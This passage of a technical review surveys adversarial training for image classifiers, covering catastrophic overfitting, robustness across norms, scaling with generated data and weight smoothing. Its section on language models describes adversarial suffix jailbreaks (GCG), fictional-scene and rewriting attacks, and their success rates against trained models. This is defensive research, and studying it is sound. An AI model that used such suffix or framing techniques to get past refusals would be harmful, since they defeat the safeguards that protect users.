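The bound covers only the perturbation that the attack found. If FGSM misses a worse one, minimizing the bound gives no guarantee against it. This may be why training with FGSM and a random start got worse, since You and Lee suggest that the loss became smooth around uninformative perturbations. PGD training also improved, though it rarely collapses at this radius, so the bound helps for reasons other than preventing catastrophic overfitting. All these figures come from the best checkpoint, so they do not measure how often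 either loss led to a collapse.

### Adapting the attack's step

Teymourian and colleagues found that a collapsed network can resist FGSM at one step size and fail at another. In one example, accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting and blame the fixed, large step. Their method, SORA, sets the largest allowed step to

0.02 / (1 − r), but at most 16/255

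where r compares the slope of the loss at the perturbed image with the slope at the start. If the slope is unchanged, r is 1 and the step takes its maximum value. If the slope has halved, the limit is about 10/255, and if it has fallen to zero, about 5/255. The method then draws a random step below this limit for each coordinate.

On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA reached 35.54% under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached 1.90% with the same settings it uses elsewhere. Removing SORA's random draw barely changed its accuracy under PGD-10, from 45.56% to 45.35%, but removing its adaptive limit reduced it to 17.23%. Like the experiment with PGD perturbations at full size, this favours step length over variety as the explanation. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout, so the adaptive limit had little effect.

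### Which causes have researchers tested by intervention?

Shortening the FGSM step or penalizing low gradient alignment can prevent the collapse. These interventions support the view that FGSM fails when the loss bends too much over the length of a step, but they don't explain why training makes the loss bend.

*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) reports an experiment that changed the data instead, adding to each image a simple pattern that identified its class. Training then collapsed at smaller radii than on the original images. The data can therefore help cause the collapse, possibly because a collapsed network can keep using easy non-robust features instead of learning more complicated robust ones. The added patterns are artificial, so the experiment does not show which features of ordinary photographs have this effect.

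Zhao and colleagues propose that the perturbations themselves contain the easy feature. They suggest that FGSM perturbations carry a faint pattern for each class, which the network learns to recognize, much as a backdoored network responds to a hidden trigger. Penalizing perturbations for resembling their class average raised the final AutoAttack accuracy of FGSM training with a random start from zero to 14.76% at a radius of 16/255. Other measurements fit this explanation less well. After the collapse, the perturbations of different classes overlapped completely, and perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training.

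They also found unusually large weights in collapsed networks. Penalizing these outliers prevented the collapse and gave 15.70%, but an ordinary ℓ2 penalty did not prevent it. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch restored stable training, but the collapse tended to return. Pan's results suggest that the damage is more widespread, because restoring the parts of the network that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

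The evidence for some other causes is weaker. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) connects the collapse to gradients that concentrate on a few input coordinates, because measures of this concentration change sharply when the collapse begins. The paper's remedy, a one-step attack based on a different norm, reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with added output penalties, but one of three runs still collapsed. The evidence for the loss of shared features that Wei and colleagues observed as a cause is also only correlational.

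The order in which several measures changed gives the curvature explanation some further support. Teymourian and colleagues tracked them batch by batch and found that gradient alignment and PertAlign fell first. The share of perturbed images with a lower loss than their clean originals, a sign that FGSM is overshooting, changed later.

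## Does robustness extend to kinds of perturbation absent from training?

A perfect training attack would prevent catastrophic overfitting, but it would still guarantee nothing against perturbations outside the threat model.

### What training in one norm leaves open

An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. This exceeds the usual ℓ2 limit of 128/255, or about 0.50. But an attack within that ℓ2 limit can change a single value by the whole 0.50, sixteen times as much as the ℓ∞ limit allows. A perturbation that uses the full ℓ2 limit fits within the ℓ∞ limit only if it spreads over at least 16² = 256 values.

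Neither the ℓ∞ nor the ℓ2 set contains the other, so perfect robustness in one norm guarantees little in the other. A network that withstands every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand ℓ2 changes only up to 8/255, a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 limit of 128/255. Conversely, full ℓ2 robustness at 128/255 guarantees ℓ∞ robustness only up to about 2.3/255.

A linear classifier shows how training can exploit this difference. Suppose its weights have an ℓ2 length of 1 and an image has a margin of 0.4. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.50 lowers the margin by 0.50 and succeeds, however the weights are arranged. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 lowers it by 1.74 if all the weights are equal, but by only 0.03 if all the weight is on one input. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore favours concentrated weights, which give no protection against the ℓ2 attack.

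An ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 would contain the whole ℓ∞ set but exclude many harmless-looking changes. If the left half of an image is black and the right half white, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 32 pixels from one extreme to the other in all three colour channels. That change has an ℓ2 length of √96, or about 9.8.

### Transfer between radii

Within one norm, the sets of allowed perturbations are nested, since every change of at most 1/255 is also a change of at most 8/255. Robustness at a large radius therefore implies robustness at smaller ones, but not the reverse. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained five 18-layer networks, each at a different ℓ∞ radius, and tested each at all five radii. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

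| Training radius | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 27.78% | 2.21% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 83.65% | 71.31% | 41.12% | 7.12% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 82.85% | 75.03% | 51.65% | 17.95% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 80.64% | 74.22% | 56.07% | 26.78% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 74.32% | 68.10% | 56.97% | 31.29% |

Training at a radius of 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by two points and gives substantial robustness at 4/255, but little at 8/255. Training at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by eleven points. When tested at 1/255, the network trained at 8/255 is nine points less accurate than the one trained at 1/255, the same gap as on clean images.

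The 31.29% in the last row is low for this kind of network, since plain PGD training ended at about 42% in several other studies. Hou and Liu's weight decay of only 0.00002 may explain part of the difference, because Tian and Mao found that weak weight decay widens the robust generalization gap.

To avoid training one network per radius, Hou and Liu also built a single network that takes the radius as an extra input and uses it to rescale and shift its internal features. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, this combined network scored 45.16%, compared with 43.10% for the network trained only at that radius. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the combined network scored 25.28% and the single-radius network 31.29%, which contradicts Hou and Liu's claim that the combined network matches or beats single-radius networks under that attack too. The combined network's drop of about 20 points between the two attacks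 suggests that PGD missed many harmful perturbations.

The combined network also led by roughly 3 to 4 points at radii of 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255, which were not used in training. However, those tests used PGD, and all three radii lie between two that were used in training.

### Training on several norms at once

Comparing accuracies across norms can mislead, because the attacks differ in difficulty. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained an 18-layer network on ℓ∞ attacks alone and measured 44.37% accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack and 56.99% under ℓ2. The ℓ2 figure is higher because the ℓ2 attack is milder, not because the network resists the unseen norm better. Under 20-step ℓ2 PGD, the same network reached 61.07%, while a network that Rice and colleagues trained on ℓ2 attacks reached 71.6% under ten-step PGD at its best checkpoint. The set-ups differ, so the ten-point gap is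 only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by training in the wrong norm.

Training on both norms is the obvious remedy. The table shows results from *Generalist++* on CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2. The last column gives accuracy on images with severe common corruptions, such as noise and blur, which were absent from every method's training.

| Training method | Clean | ℓ∞ AutoAttack | ℓ2 AutoAttack | Corrupted images |
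|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.32% | 44.37% | 56.99% | 75.20% |
| Average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 losses | 85.61% | 39.48% | 61.34% | 74.04% |
| MSD (picks the most harmful norm at each attack step) | 82.91% | 46.08% | 58.97% | 45.79% |
| E-AT (trains on ℓ1 and ℓ∞) | 72.68% | 34.98% | 55.70% | 36.81% |
| Generalist, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 86.94% | 46.24% | 65.09% | 76.41% |
| Generalist, clean, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 88.03% | 43.23% | 63.40% | 77.76% |

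Averaging the two losses raised ℓ2 robustness by four points and lowered ℓ∞ robustness by five, without reducing clean accuracy. Generalist trains a separate copy of the network on each task, averages their weights, and periodically restarts every copy from the average. It improved on ℓ∞ training in almost every column of the results table, but part of the gain may come from weight averaging, which the plain ℓ∞ run did not use.

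The paper also reports a "union" score of 55.67% for the two-norm version, but this score is the mean of its ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies. The share of images classified correctly under both attacks cannot exceed the lower accuracy, 46.24%.

On ImageNet, two-norm Generalist raised ℓ2 accuracy by less than two points. The limits were 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 64/255 for ℓ2, so an ℓ2 perturbation again fits within the ℓ∞ limit if it is spread evenly over at least 256 values. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has about 150,000 values, so ℓ∞ training may already cover most of the ℓ2 perturbations that matter.

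Training against attacks in two norms can sometimes give robustness to attacks in a third. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so an ℓ1 attack of size a lowers a linear classifier's margin by at most a times its largest absolute weight. An ℓ∞ attack of size b lowers it by at most b times the sum of the absolute weights. The squared ℓ2 norm of the weights is at most the largest absolute weight times that sum. A linear classifier that withstands both attacks therefore withstands any ℓ2 attack of size up to √(ab), a guarantee that deep networks lack. With the common limits of 2000/255 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, √(ab) is about 126/255, almost exactly the usual ℓ2 limit.

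E-AT relies on this geometry. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) tested CIFAR-10 networks against unseen attacks that are not bounded by any ℓp norm. In the worst case over these attacks, networks trained with E-AT, or on the most harmful norm for each image, were almost twice as robust as the best network not trained on multiple norms. Their clean accuracy was only slightly lower than that of the other robust networks.

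That is hard to reconcile with the poor E-AT results in the table. One reason could be that E-AT also protects against ℓ1 attacks, which the *Generalist++* comparison does not include. The corruption figures for E-AT and MSD also look doubtful. On a related set of mildly altered images, MSD scored 48.03% with the 18-layer network and 85.75% with a wider one, although the two networks' clean accuracies differed by only about three points. In the remaining rows, accuracy on corrupted images mostly rises with clean accuracy and has little relation to robustness in either norm.

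### Which training choices help against unseen perturbations?

The broadest comparison is of fine-tuning, where training starts from a network already trained on a large image collection. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 configurations, which combine 40 pretrained networks, two losses (ordinary adversarial training and TRADES), three fine-tuning procedures and six small datasets. All train against ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255. The tests cover clean images, ℓ∞ attacks of the same size, ℓ2 attacks of size 2, ℓ1 attacks of size 75, and common corruptions. Only the last three are new to the network.

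The study sums each configuration's accuracy over the datasets and tests, for a maximum score of 30. The length and extent of fine-tuning made the largest difference. The best score was 19.79, an average accuracy of 66%, after 50 epochs of updating all the weights. After five epochs, the best score was 7.73, or 26%. The runs were tuned separately, so comparing them does not show how robustness develops within one run.

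The loss mattered too. The best network was ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, trained with the TRADES loss. With ordinary adversarial training, the same pretrained network's average accuracy was 13 points lower, at 15.99. The best purely attention-based network, a Swin transformer, scored 18.05, and the best small network scored 15.83.

Pretraining with attacks helped most when fine-tuning was short. Models pretrained this way took the first four places after five epochs of fine-tuning, but reached only ninth place after 50. This ranking doesn't separate the effect of the pretraining method from that of the amount of data, because the winning ConvNeXt had learned from a much larger version of ImageNet. When both versions of the model learned from the standard ImageNet and used TRADES, the one pretrained with attacks scored 16.63 and the one with ordinary pretraining scored 16.42.

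The study also recommends switching to a different loss after robust pretraining. But all the robustly pretrained networks had used ordinary adversarial training, so switching always meant switching to TRADES, which did better overall anyway.

Configurations that did well on one test usually did well on the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because some configurations barely learned the task and so ranked low on every test. The average also uses absolute values, so a strong trade-off between two tests would raise it as much as strong agreement would. Clean accuracy correlated most closely with accuracy on corruptions and least with accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, which fits the pattern in the CIFAR-10 table.

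### Do different kinds of robustness peak together?

Few researchers have measured whether the checkpoint that early stopping selects is also the best one against other attacks. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence in *MultiRobustBench*, which tests networks on nine types of attack at twenty strengths each. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs on the usual schedule and saved a checkpoint every five epochs.

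The main run used LPIPS to limit the size of the training attack. LPIPS measures the distance between two images by comparing a separate network's responses to them, and it matches human perception better than ℓp norms do. Robustness to LPIPS attacks declined after about epoch 100. Robustness to most other types, including ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, was highest at the last epoch. The exception was elastic attacks, which warp the image. Robustness to them fell during training, and adding them to the training hardly changed the robustness curves.

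In this run, stopping at the peak for the trained attack would have left the network less robust to most of the others. However, each curve shows the ratio of the network's accuracy to that of a network trained on the attack being tested, at the strength where this ratio is lowest, so a curve for one standard strength could peak at a different epoch.

For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training, Dai and colleagues give only combined scores. The average over all attacks generally kept rising, while the lowest score dropped within 50 epochs and then stayed about level. The average includes clean images and many weak attacks, so late gains in clean accuracy could explain part of the rise. Separate curves for each unseen attack appear to be missing for ℓ∞ training at 8/255, the setting used for most of the evidence on robust overfitting.

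There may be no conflict at small training radii, because robust overfitting is mild or absent there and gives little reason to stop early. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* reports that overfitting is mild or absent at small radii in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training.

None of the sixteen published defences in the benchmark was robust to every attack. The best averaged 68% of the specialists' accuracy, but each defence fell to 3.3% or less of that accuracy on at least one attack.

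### From short to long attacks on language models

An attacker can add a suffix, a string of tokens (words or word fragments), to the end of a harmful request so that a language model answers instead of refusing. Longer suffixes give the attacker more freedom, but creating them during training takes a lot of computation. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied whether training on short suffixes protects against long ones.

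Their theorem concerns a one-layer transformer with linear attention. It reads N solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer for a new input. An attacker appends M further examples and can shift each of their inputs by a limited distance. Up to constants, the error under attack is at most

d + d²/N + N² · (√M_test / M_train)⁴

where d is the number of values in each input, and M_train and M_test are the suffix lengths in training and testing. If the test suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the training suffix keeps the last term unchanged.

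The theorem's guarantee is weaker for short training suffixes than for long ones. With N = 100 and a test suffix of 100, the last term of the bound is 1 after training at length 100 but 10,000 after training at length 10. Training in this model works by shrinking the predictions towards zero, like the ridge penalty in Sabelli's analysis. The full bound is always at least four times the error of a model that ignores the examples and answers zero, so it describes how the required training length scales but cannot guarantee a useful model.

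Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. They generated the suffixes for both stages with GCG, which uses gradients to help choose tokens. In every model, the attack's success rate had a correlation above 0.7 with √M_test / M_train, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths in testing and training. Other ratios that rise with the test length and fall with the training length could correlate as well, so this result doesn't establish that the relationship involves a square root.

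Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in all experiments. It took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes. Adversarial training also made the models' answers to ordinary requests somewhat worse.

The link with length was less consistent against other suffix attacks. For the GCQ attack, the correlation was about 0.7 in three models but zero in Llama-3. Two other attacks almost never succeeded after training, so there was little variation to explain.

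Training gave mixed results against attacks that don't use a suffix. DeepInception, which hides the request in a fictional scene, succeeded 76% of the time against the original Vicuna model and never after training on 20-token suffixes. The same training cut the success rate of PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, from 84% to 42%, but the rate was 55% after training on 50-token suffixes.

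## How far do more data, larger models and weight smoothing close the gap?

Networks lose much of their robustness on new images even when tested with the same attack used in training. A remedy can narrow this robust generalization gap by lowering robust test error or by raising robust training error, but only a lower test error makes the network more useful.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

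In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared ordinary and robust learning on two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each class. Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, and each coordinate equals the label (+1 or −1) plus independent noise of standard deviation 5. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results to get its weights.

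After one training example, those weights are mostly noise. On a clean test input the noise largely cancels across the 10,000 coordinates while the signal adds up, so the classifier is almost always right. But an ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and in that sum the noise does not cancel. These are the errors for an attack of size 0.5:

| Training examples | Clean test error | Robust test error |
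|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | Nearly 100% |
| 4 | Nearly 0% | 71% |
| 9 | Nearly 0% | 1.2% |
| 25 | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% |

Robust training error is zero in every row, so the gap equals the robust test error. A robust classifier exists in every case, because the attack removes only half the average margin of the ideal weights, and the learner just needs more examples to find those weights.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian data, a better algorithm cannot remove the need for extra examples. If the noise grows in proportion to d^(1/4), where d is the number of coordinates, a single example can be enough for high clean accuracy at any d. At a fixed attack radius, however, every algorithm needs at least about √d/log d examples to do much better than guessing under attack. The theorem does not give a sample size for photographs.

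### Unlabelled images

The extra examples don't have to come with labels. In the Gaussian case, the classifier trained on one example labels clean inputs correctly 99.996% of the time, so it can label the other eight itself. Yair Carmon and colleagues proved in 2019 that this procedure, called self-training, closes the gap in sample size between ordinary and robust learning in the Gaussian model.

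Rice and colleagues tested the same idea on CIFAR-10 by adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs, to which an ordinary classifier had assigned labels. Each batch contained equal numbers of these photographs and CIFAR-10 training images. The best checkpoint of an 18-layer network had a robust test error of 40.2%, compared with 46.7% without the extra images.

The average error over the last five epochs was 47.1%, no better than early stopping without extra data. The main reason was that robust test error varied by almost 10 points between checkpoints, even after training error had settled. Robust overfitting was not the main cause, because the smoothed test curve stayed fairly flat. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is only about half a point, so the checkpoints must really have differed in robustness. Extra data made the best checkpoint much better, but the last checkpoint was still not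 a safe choice. Each epoch also took twice the computation, so the comparison matches checkpoint selection but not compute.

### Generated images

Image generators can supply far more training examples than collections of photographs can. The table shows how accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255 has risen with their use.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
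|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers, wide (2019) | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 18 layers (2021) | 100 million generated | 87.35% | 58.63% |
| 70 layers, wide (2023) | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 94 layers, wide (2024) | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first two rows come from an old copy of the RobustBench leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website. The 18-layer network almost matches the much larger one above it and is about 11 points more robust than the same design usually is without extra data.

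The most robust network in the table has a clean accuracy of 93.68%. That is still almost six points below the 99.44% of the ordinary reference network in *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones.

### What the scaling study measured

The 2024 result comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on sets of 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. To the losses they fitted the formula

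loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss is the TRADES loss, which mixes clean and robust performance. E is the part that neither a larger network nor more images can remove, and both B and E depend on image quality.

They measured image quality by FID, a distance between the feature statistics of generated and real images. With one of the best generators, which had an FID of 1.76, E was 0.56. The formula predicts that E would be 0.48 for perfect images, which have an FID of zero. For images with an FID of 14, it predicts a floor of about 0.7, however many of them the network trains on.

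In these runs, the networks saw almost every image only once, so they had no fixed training set to memorize, and their loss on the next batch measured performance on new generated images. Networks trained on poor images still overfitted, and sooner than those trained on good ones. They had fitted the generator's images at the expense of real ones. Early theories of memorization do not cover this gap between generated and real images.

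The fits also showed that, with good images, the numbers of parameters and images should grow at about the same rate, so a fourfold computing budget calls for roughly twice as many of each. Earlier researchers had made their networks too large for their data. Using as much compute as the previous record-holder, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from 70.69%. Another network, trained without any real images, reached 71.7%.

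Their largest run used 500 million training samples and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. About one sample in eight was a real CIFAR-10 image, so the run used each of the 50,000 real images about 1,250 times. Ordinary PGD training starts to lose test robustness after about 100 passes over the data. Mixing in enough new images evidently makes repetition far less harmful, though the run also used TRADES, softened labels and weight averaging.

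### Is 100% robust accuracy possible?

The scaling formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% with perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors current in 2024. This estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is not very reliable, but it suggests that closing the gap through scale alone would take a very large amount of computation.

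The attacked test images themselves may partly explain the limit. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified, and were 25% less accurate than on the clean versions. Assuming they would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or made it look like another class. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Some rise was inevitable, since the team removed only images that the network had got wrong. The judgments also came from only three researchers, a small and unrepresentative panel.

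Still, the result strengthens the label-noise explanation of robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues' theorem guarantees only a little label noise when the clean photographs are unambiguous, but here changes of at most 8/255 altered what people saw in about 7% of test images. Attacks on a highly robust network may alter what people see more often than attacks on the weaker networks in most overfitting experiments. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary signs that the attacks used in training also produce invalid images.

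### Wider networks

Making a network wider can lower its robust test error but increase the gap. Li and Li trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with PGD and multiplied the number of filters in each layer by 1, 2, 5 or 10.

| Width | Clean test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.56% | 64.19% | 43.39% | 20.8 |
| 2 | 84.92% | 79.82% | 43.74% | 36.1 |
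| 5 | 85.83% | 97.37% | 46.25% | 51.1 |
| 10 | 86.05% | 99.57% | 50.08% | 49.5 |

The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so the last network has about a hundred times as many as the first. Robust training accuracy rose by 35 points but robust test accuracy by less than 7, so the extra capacity mainly improved the fit to the training set. The narrowest network has the smallest gap between training and test accuracy, although it is the least robust on new images.

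Li and Li note that the gap shrinks again in the largest networks. On CIFAR-10 it shrinks by only 1.6 points. Training accuracy had almost reached 100%, so the gap was bound to shrink if test accuracy kept rising.

In their MNIST runs, at a radius of 0.3, robust test accuracy and the gap both rose abruptly once the networks were large enough. Small convolutional networks gave every image the same answer and scored 11.35%, with almost no gap. At twelve times the original size, robust test accuracy was 77.96% and the gap was 21 points. At sixteen times, they were 83.43% and 16 points. These results fit Li and Li's argument that robust classification needs more capacity than ordinary classification, but they cover too small a range of sizes to test whether the capacity needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

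Rice and colleagues separated the effect of width from that of training time. In 28-layer networks, increasing the width from 10 to 20 lowered the best robust test error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. Error rose by 7.0 points after the best checkpoint in the wider network, compared with 8.2 in the narrower one. Doubling the width therefore reduced error less than stopping at the best epoch did, and early stopping helped the wider network almost as much as the narrower one.

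As network width increased, the final test error fell, rose and then fell again from a width of about 5. This is the double descent known from ordinary training, but here the second fall began at widths well below those needed to fit all the attacked training images. Robust overfitting occurred at every width, so double descent in network size doesn't explain it.

### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke gave a theoretical reason for large networks in 2021. Their law of robustness says that a network with p parameters can fit n noisy labels below the noise level only if its output changes steeply somewhere:

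L ≥ about √(nd/p)

Here d is the number of input values, and L is the largest change in output per unit change in input. The inputs typically have a length of about 1. A smooth fit, with L close to 1, therefore needs about nd parameters.

The proof starts from the fact that, in many dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs if the data are suitably spread out. Any one such function therefore has a probability of only about e^(−nd/L²) of matching the random noise in n labels. A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match the noise only when p reaches about nd/L².

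For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, the same count as in Li and Li's memorizing network. Ignoring unknown constants, a typical 18-layer network with 11 million parameters would need an L of at least 3.7. Photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which would lower the requirement. The law also applies only to networks that fit the noise, and a network trained in one pass through fresh images need not fit it.

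A smooth fit to the training data does not guarantee robustness on new data. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two as an open problem, which *Does Order Matter* studies using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can match random signs on a sample. Fitting noisy labels forces a robust generalization gap, which is possible only if the set of robust losses has high enough complexity. That complexity is at most eight times the complexity of the functions themselves, which depends on L. L must therefore grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), the same rate as without an attack.

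This rate places almost no constraint on an image classifier. With 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 224 for inputs with two values but only 1.004 for inputs with 3,072. The rate also doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it can't be used to show that a larger network generalizes better. The bound does depend on the attack radius when the proof is restricted to functions with a low robust loss.

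The first step even links smoothness to a larger gap. With a label noise variance of 0.04, a perfect fit to the clean training data and an attack radius of 0.1, the lower bound on the gap is 0.04 − (0.1L)², which is zero for L = 2 and 0.03 for L = 1. The bound is higher for the smoother function (L = 1) only because its robust training loss has a lower upper bound, so the function need not be worse on new data.

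### One step of adversarial weight perturbation

AWP leaves the data and the network alone and changes which solution training finds. Wu, Xia and Wang introduced it in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). Each update has three parts:

1. PGD perturbs the images in the batch, as usual.
2. The program moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss on those images. In each layer the move is at most a fixed fraction of the length of the weights, such as 0.5%.
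3. It computes the gradient at the moved weights, then applies that gradient to the original weights.

Suppose a layer has the weights (3, 4), which have length 5, so AWP can move them by at most 0.025. The gradient is (0, 2), and the curvature along the second weight is 20. AWP moves the weights to (3, 4.025), where the gradient is (0, 2.5), and applies that gradient to the original weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, they become (3, 3.75), whereas an ordinary step would give (3, 3.8). Higher curvature would make the difference larger.

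Over many updates, AWP leads to weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. For example, a sharp minimum with a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 400 has a loss of 0.225 at a distance of 0.025. A flat minimum with a loss of 0.12 and a curvature of 4 has a loss of only 0.121 at the same distance, so AWP leads to the flat one even though it fits the training images less well. Xu and Zhang found a higher robust training loss under AWP, so part of the smaller gap comes from a weaker fit.

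But AWP also lowers robust test error. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues reported these accuracies under 20-step PGD:

| Method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.79% | 44.44% |
| PGD training with AWP | 55.39% | 54.73% |

AWP's gain is 2.6 points at the best checkpoint and 10.3 at the last, so early stopping would also provide most of the benefit that AWP appears to have when final networks are compared. AWP raises the number of gradients per batch in ten-step PGD training from eleven to twelve, an increase of about 9%.

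*Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that an 18-layer network trained with AWP reached 50.09% accuracy under AutoAttack and 81.11% clean accuracy. Plain PGD training reached between 47.35% and 47.99% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint in the comparisons of low-loss and label-noise methods, so AWP's advantage is again about 2 to 3 points. The advantage seems much smaller on CIFAR-100, where *Robust Alignment* reports 25.16% for AWP and Wang and colleagues measured 24.84% for plain PGD training, though in a different set-up.

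Flatness may not explain the gain. Perturbing the weights only to raise the loss on low-loss images gave 50.70% at the best checkpoint, about as much as AWP. AWP may therefore help mainly by keeping the network from fitting those images too closely.

### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging doesn't affect training at all in its simplest form. After each update, the program also updates a second set of weights:

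average ← τ · average + (1 − τ) · current weights

At a high learning rate, gradient noise makes the current weights fluctuate around a better position. If each deviation keeps 90% of its size from one update to the next, averaging the weights with τ = 0.995 reduces the typical deviation to about a fifth. Averaging adds negligible computation because it needs no gradients.

However, the average mostly reflects recent weights. With τ = 0.995, it mostly covers the last 200 updates, about half an epoch on CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128. With τ = 0.999, it mostly covers less than three epochs. Robust overfitting develops over dozens of epochs, so the averaged weights overfit too.

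In Wang and colleagues' runs with an 18-layer network and the usual tenfold learning-rate cuts, weight averaging raised the best AutoAttack accuracy from 47.51% to 49.89% and the final accuracy from 42.31% to 43.83%. But the drop from best to final accuracy grew slightly, from 5.2 to 6.1 points. It nearly disappeared only when they also made the cuts much smaller, as in ReBAT.

### Augmentation and consistency training

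Rice and colleagues' trials of cutout and mixup are a fair test because both methods add almost no computation and every run used the same network, number of epochs and training attack. The researchers tried several strengths of each method and kept the best, but neither method lowered the best robust test error by more than 0.4 points. Clean error at the best checkpoints was 16.4% for cutout and 19.0% for mixup, compared with 18.2% for the early-stopped network.

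*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* reached a more favourable conclusion about augmentation by combining it with weight averaging. With CutMix, a wide 70-layer network reached 60.07% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra data. Averaging helps only if the averaged checkpoints are good, and augmentation keeps later checkpoints from getting worse.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest a more limited benefit for smaller networks. After 200 epochs, CutMix with weight averaging reached a final accuracy of 49.59%, about the same as the best checkpoint with averaging alone, so CutMix could replace early stopping but did not improve on it.

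Consistency training adds a penalty when a network gives different answers to related versions of an image. The method that Jihoon Tack and colleagues published in 2022 alters each image in two random ways, attacks both versions and penalizes differences between the two predictions. This roughly doubles the computation per image, so a fair comparison would give the same total computation to training without the penalty. Longer runs alone are unlikely to help, though, because going from 200 to 400 epochs lowered robust accuracy in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training*.

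ReBAT tests a related idea with better controls, by penalizing the model for differing from its weight-averaged copy. With the learning rate, number of epochs and averaging held fixed, the penalty added only 0.64 points of final AutoAttack accuracy to a run that already overfitted very little.

### Which gains add up?

Combining more data with a larger network lowers the error by less than the sum of their separate gains. In the figures that Rice and colleagues give, adding unlabelled images lowers the best robust test error of the 18-layer network by 6.5 points, and using a wide network without them lowers it by 3.5. If these gains added, doing both would lower the error by 10 points. The wide network of Carmon and colleagues, which was trained with unlabelled images, had an error of 38.5%, only 8.2 points below that of the 18-layer network. The shortfall is approximate because the attacks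 may have differed slightly. The scaling formula cannot be used to test whether the gains add, because it assumes that the contributions of size and data to the loss do.

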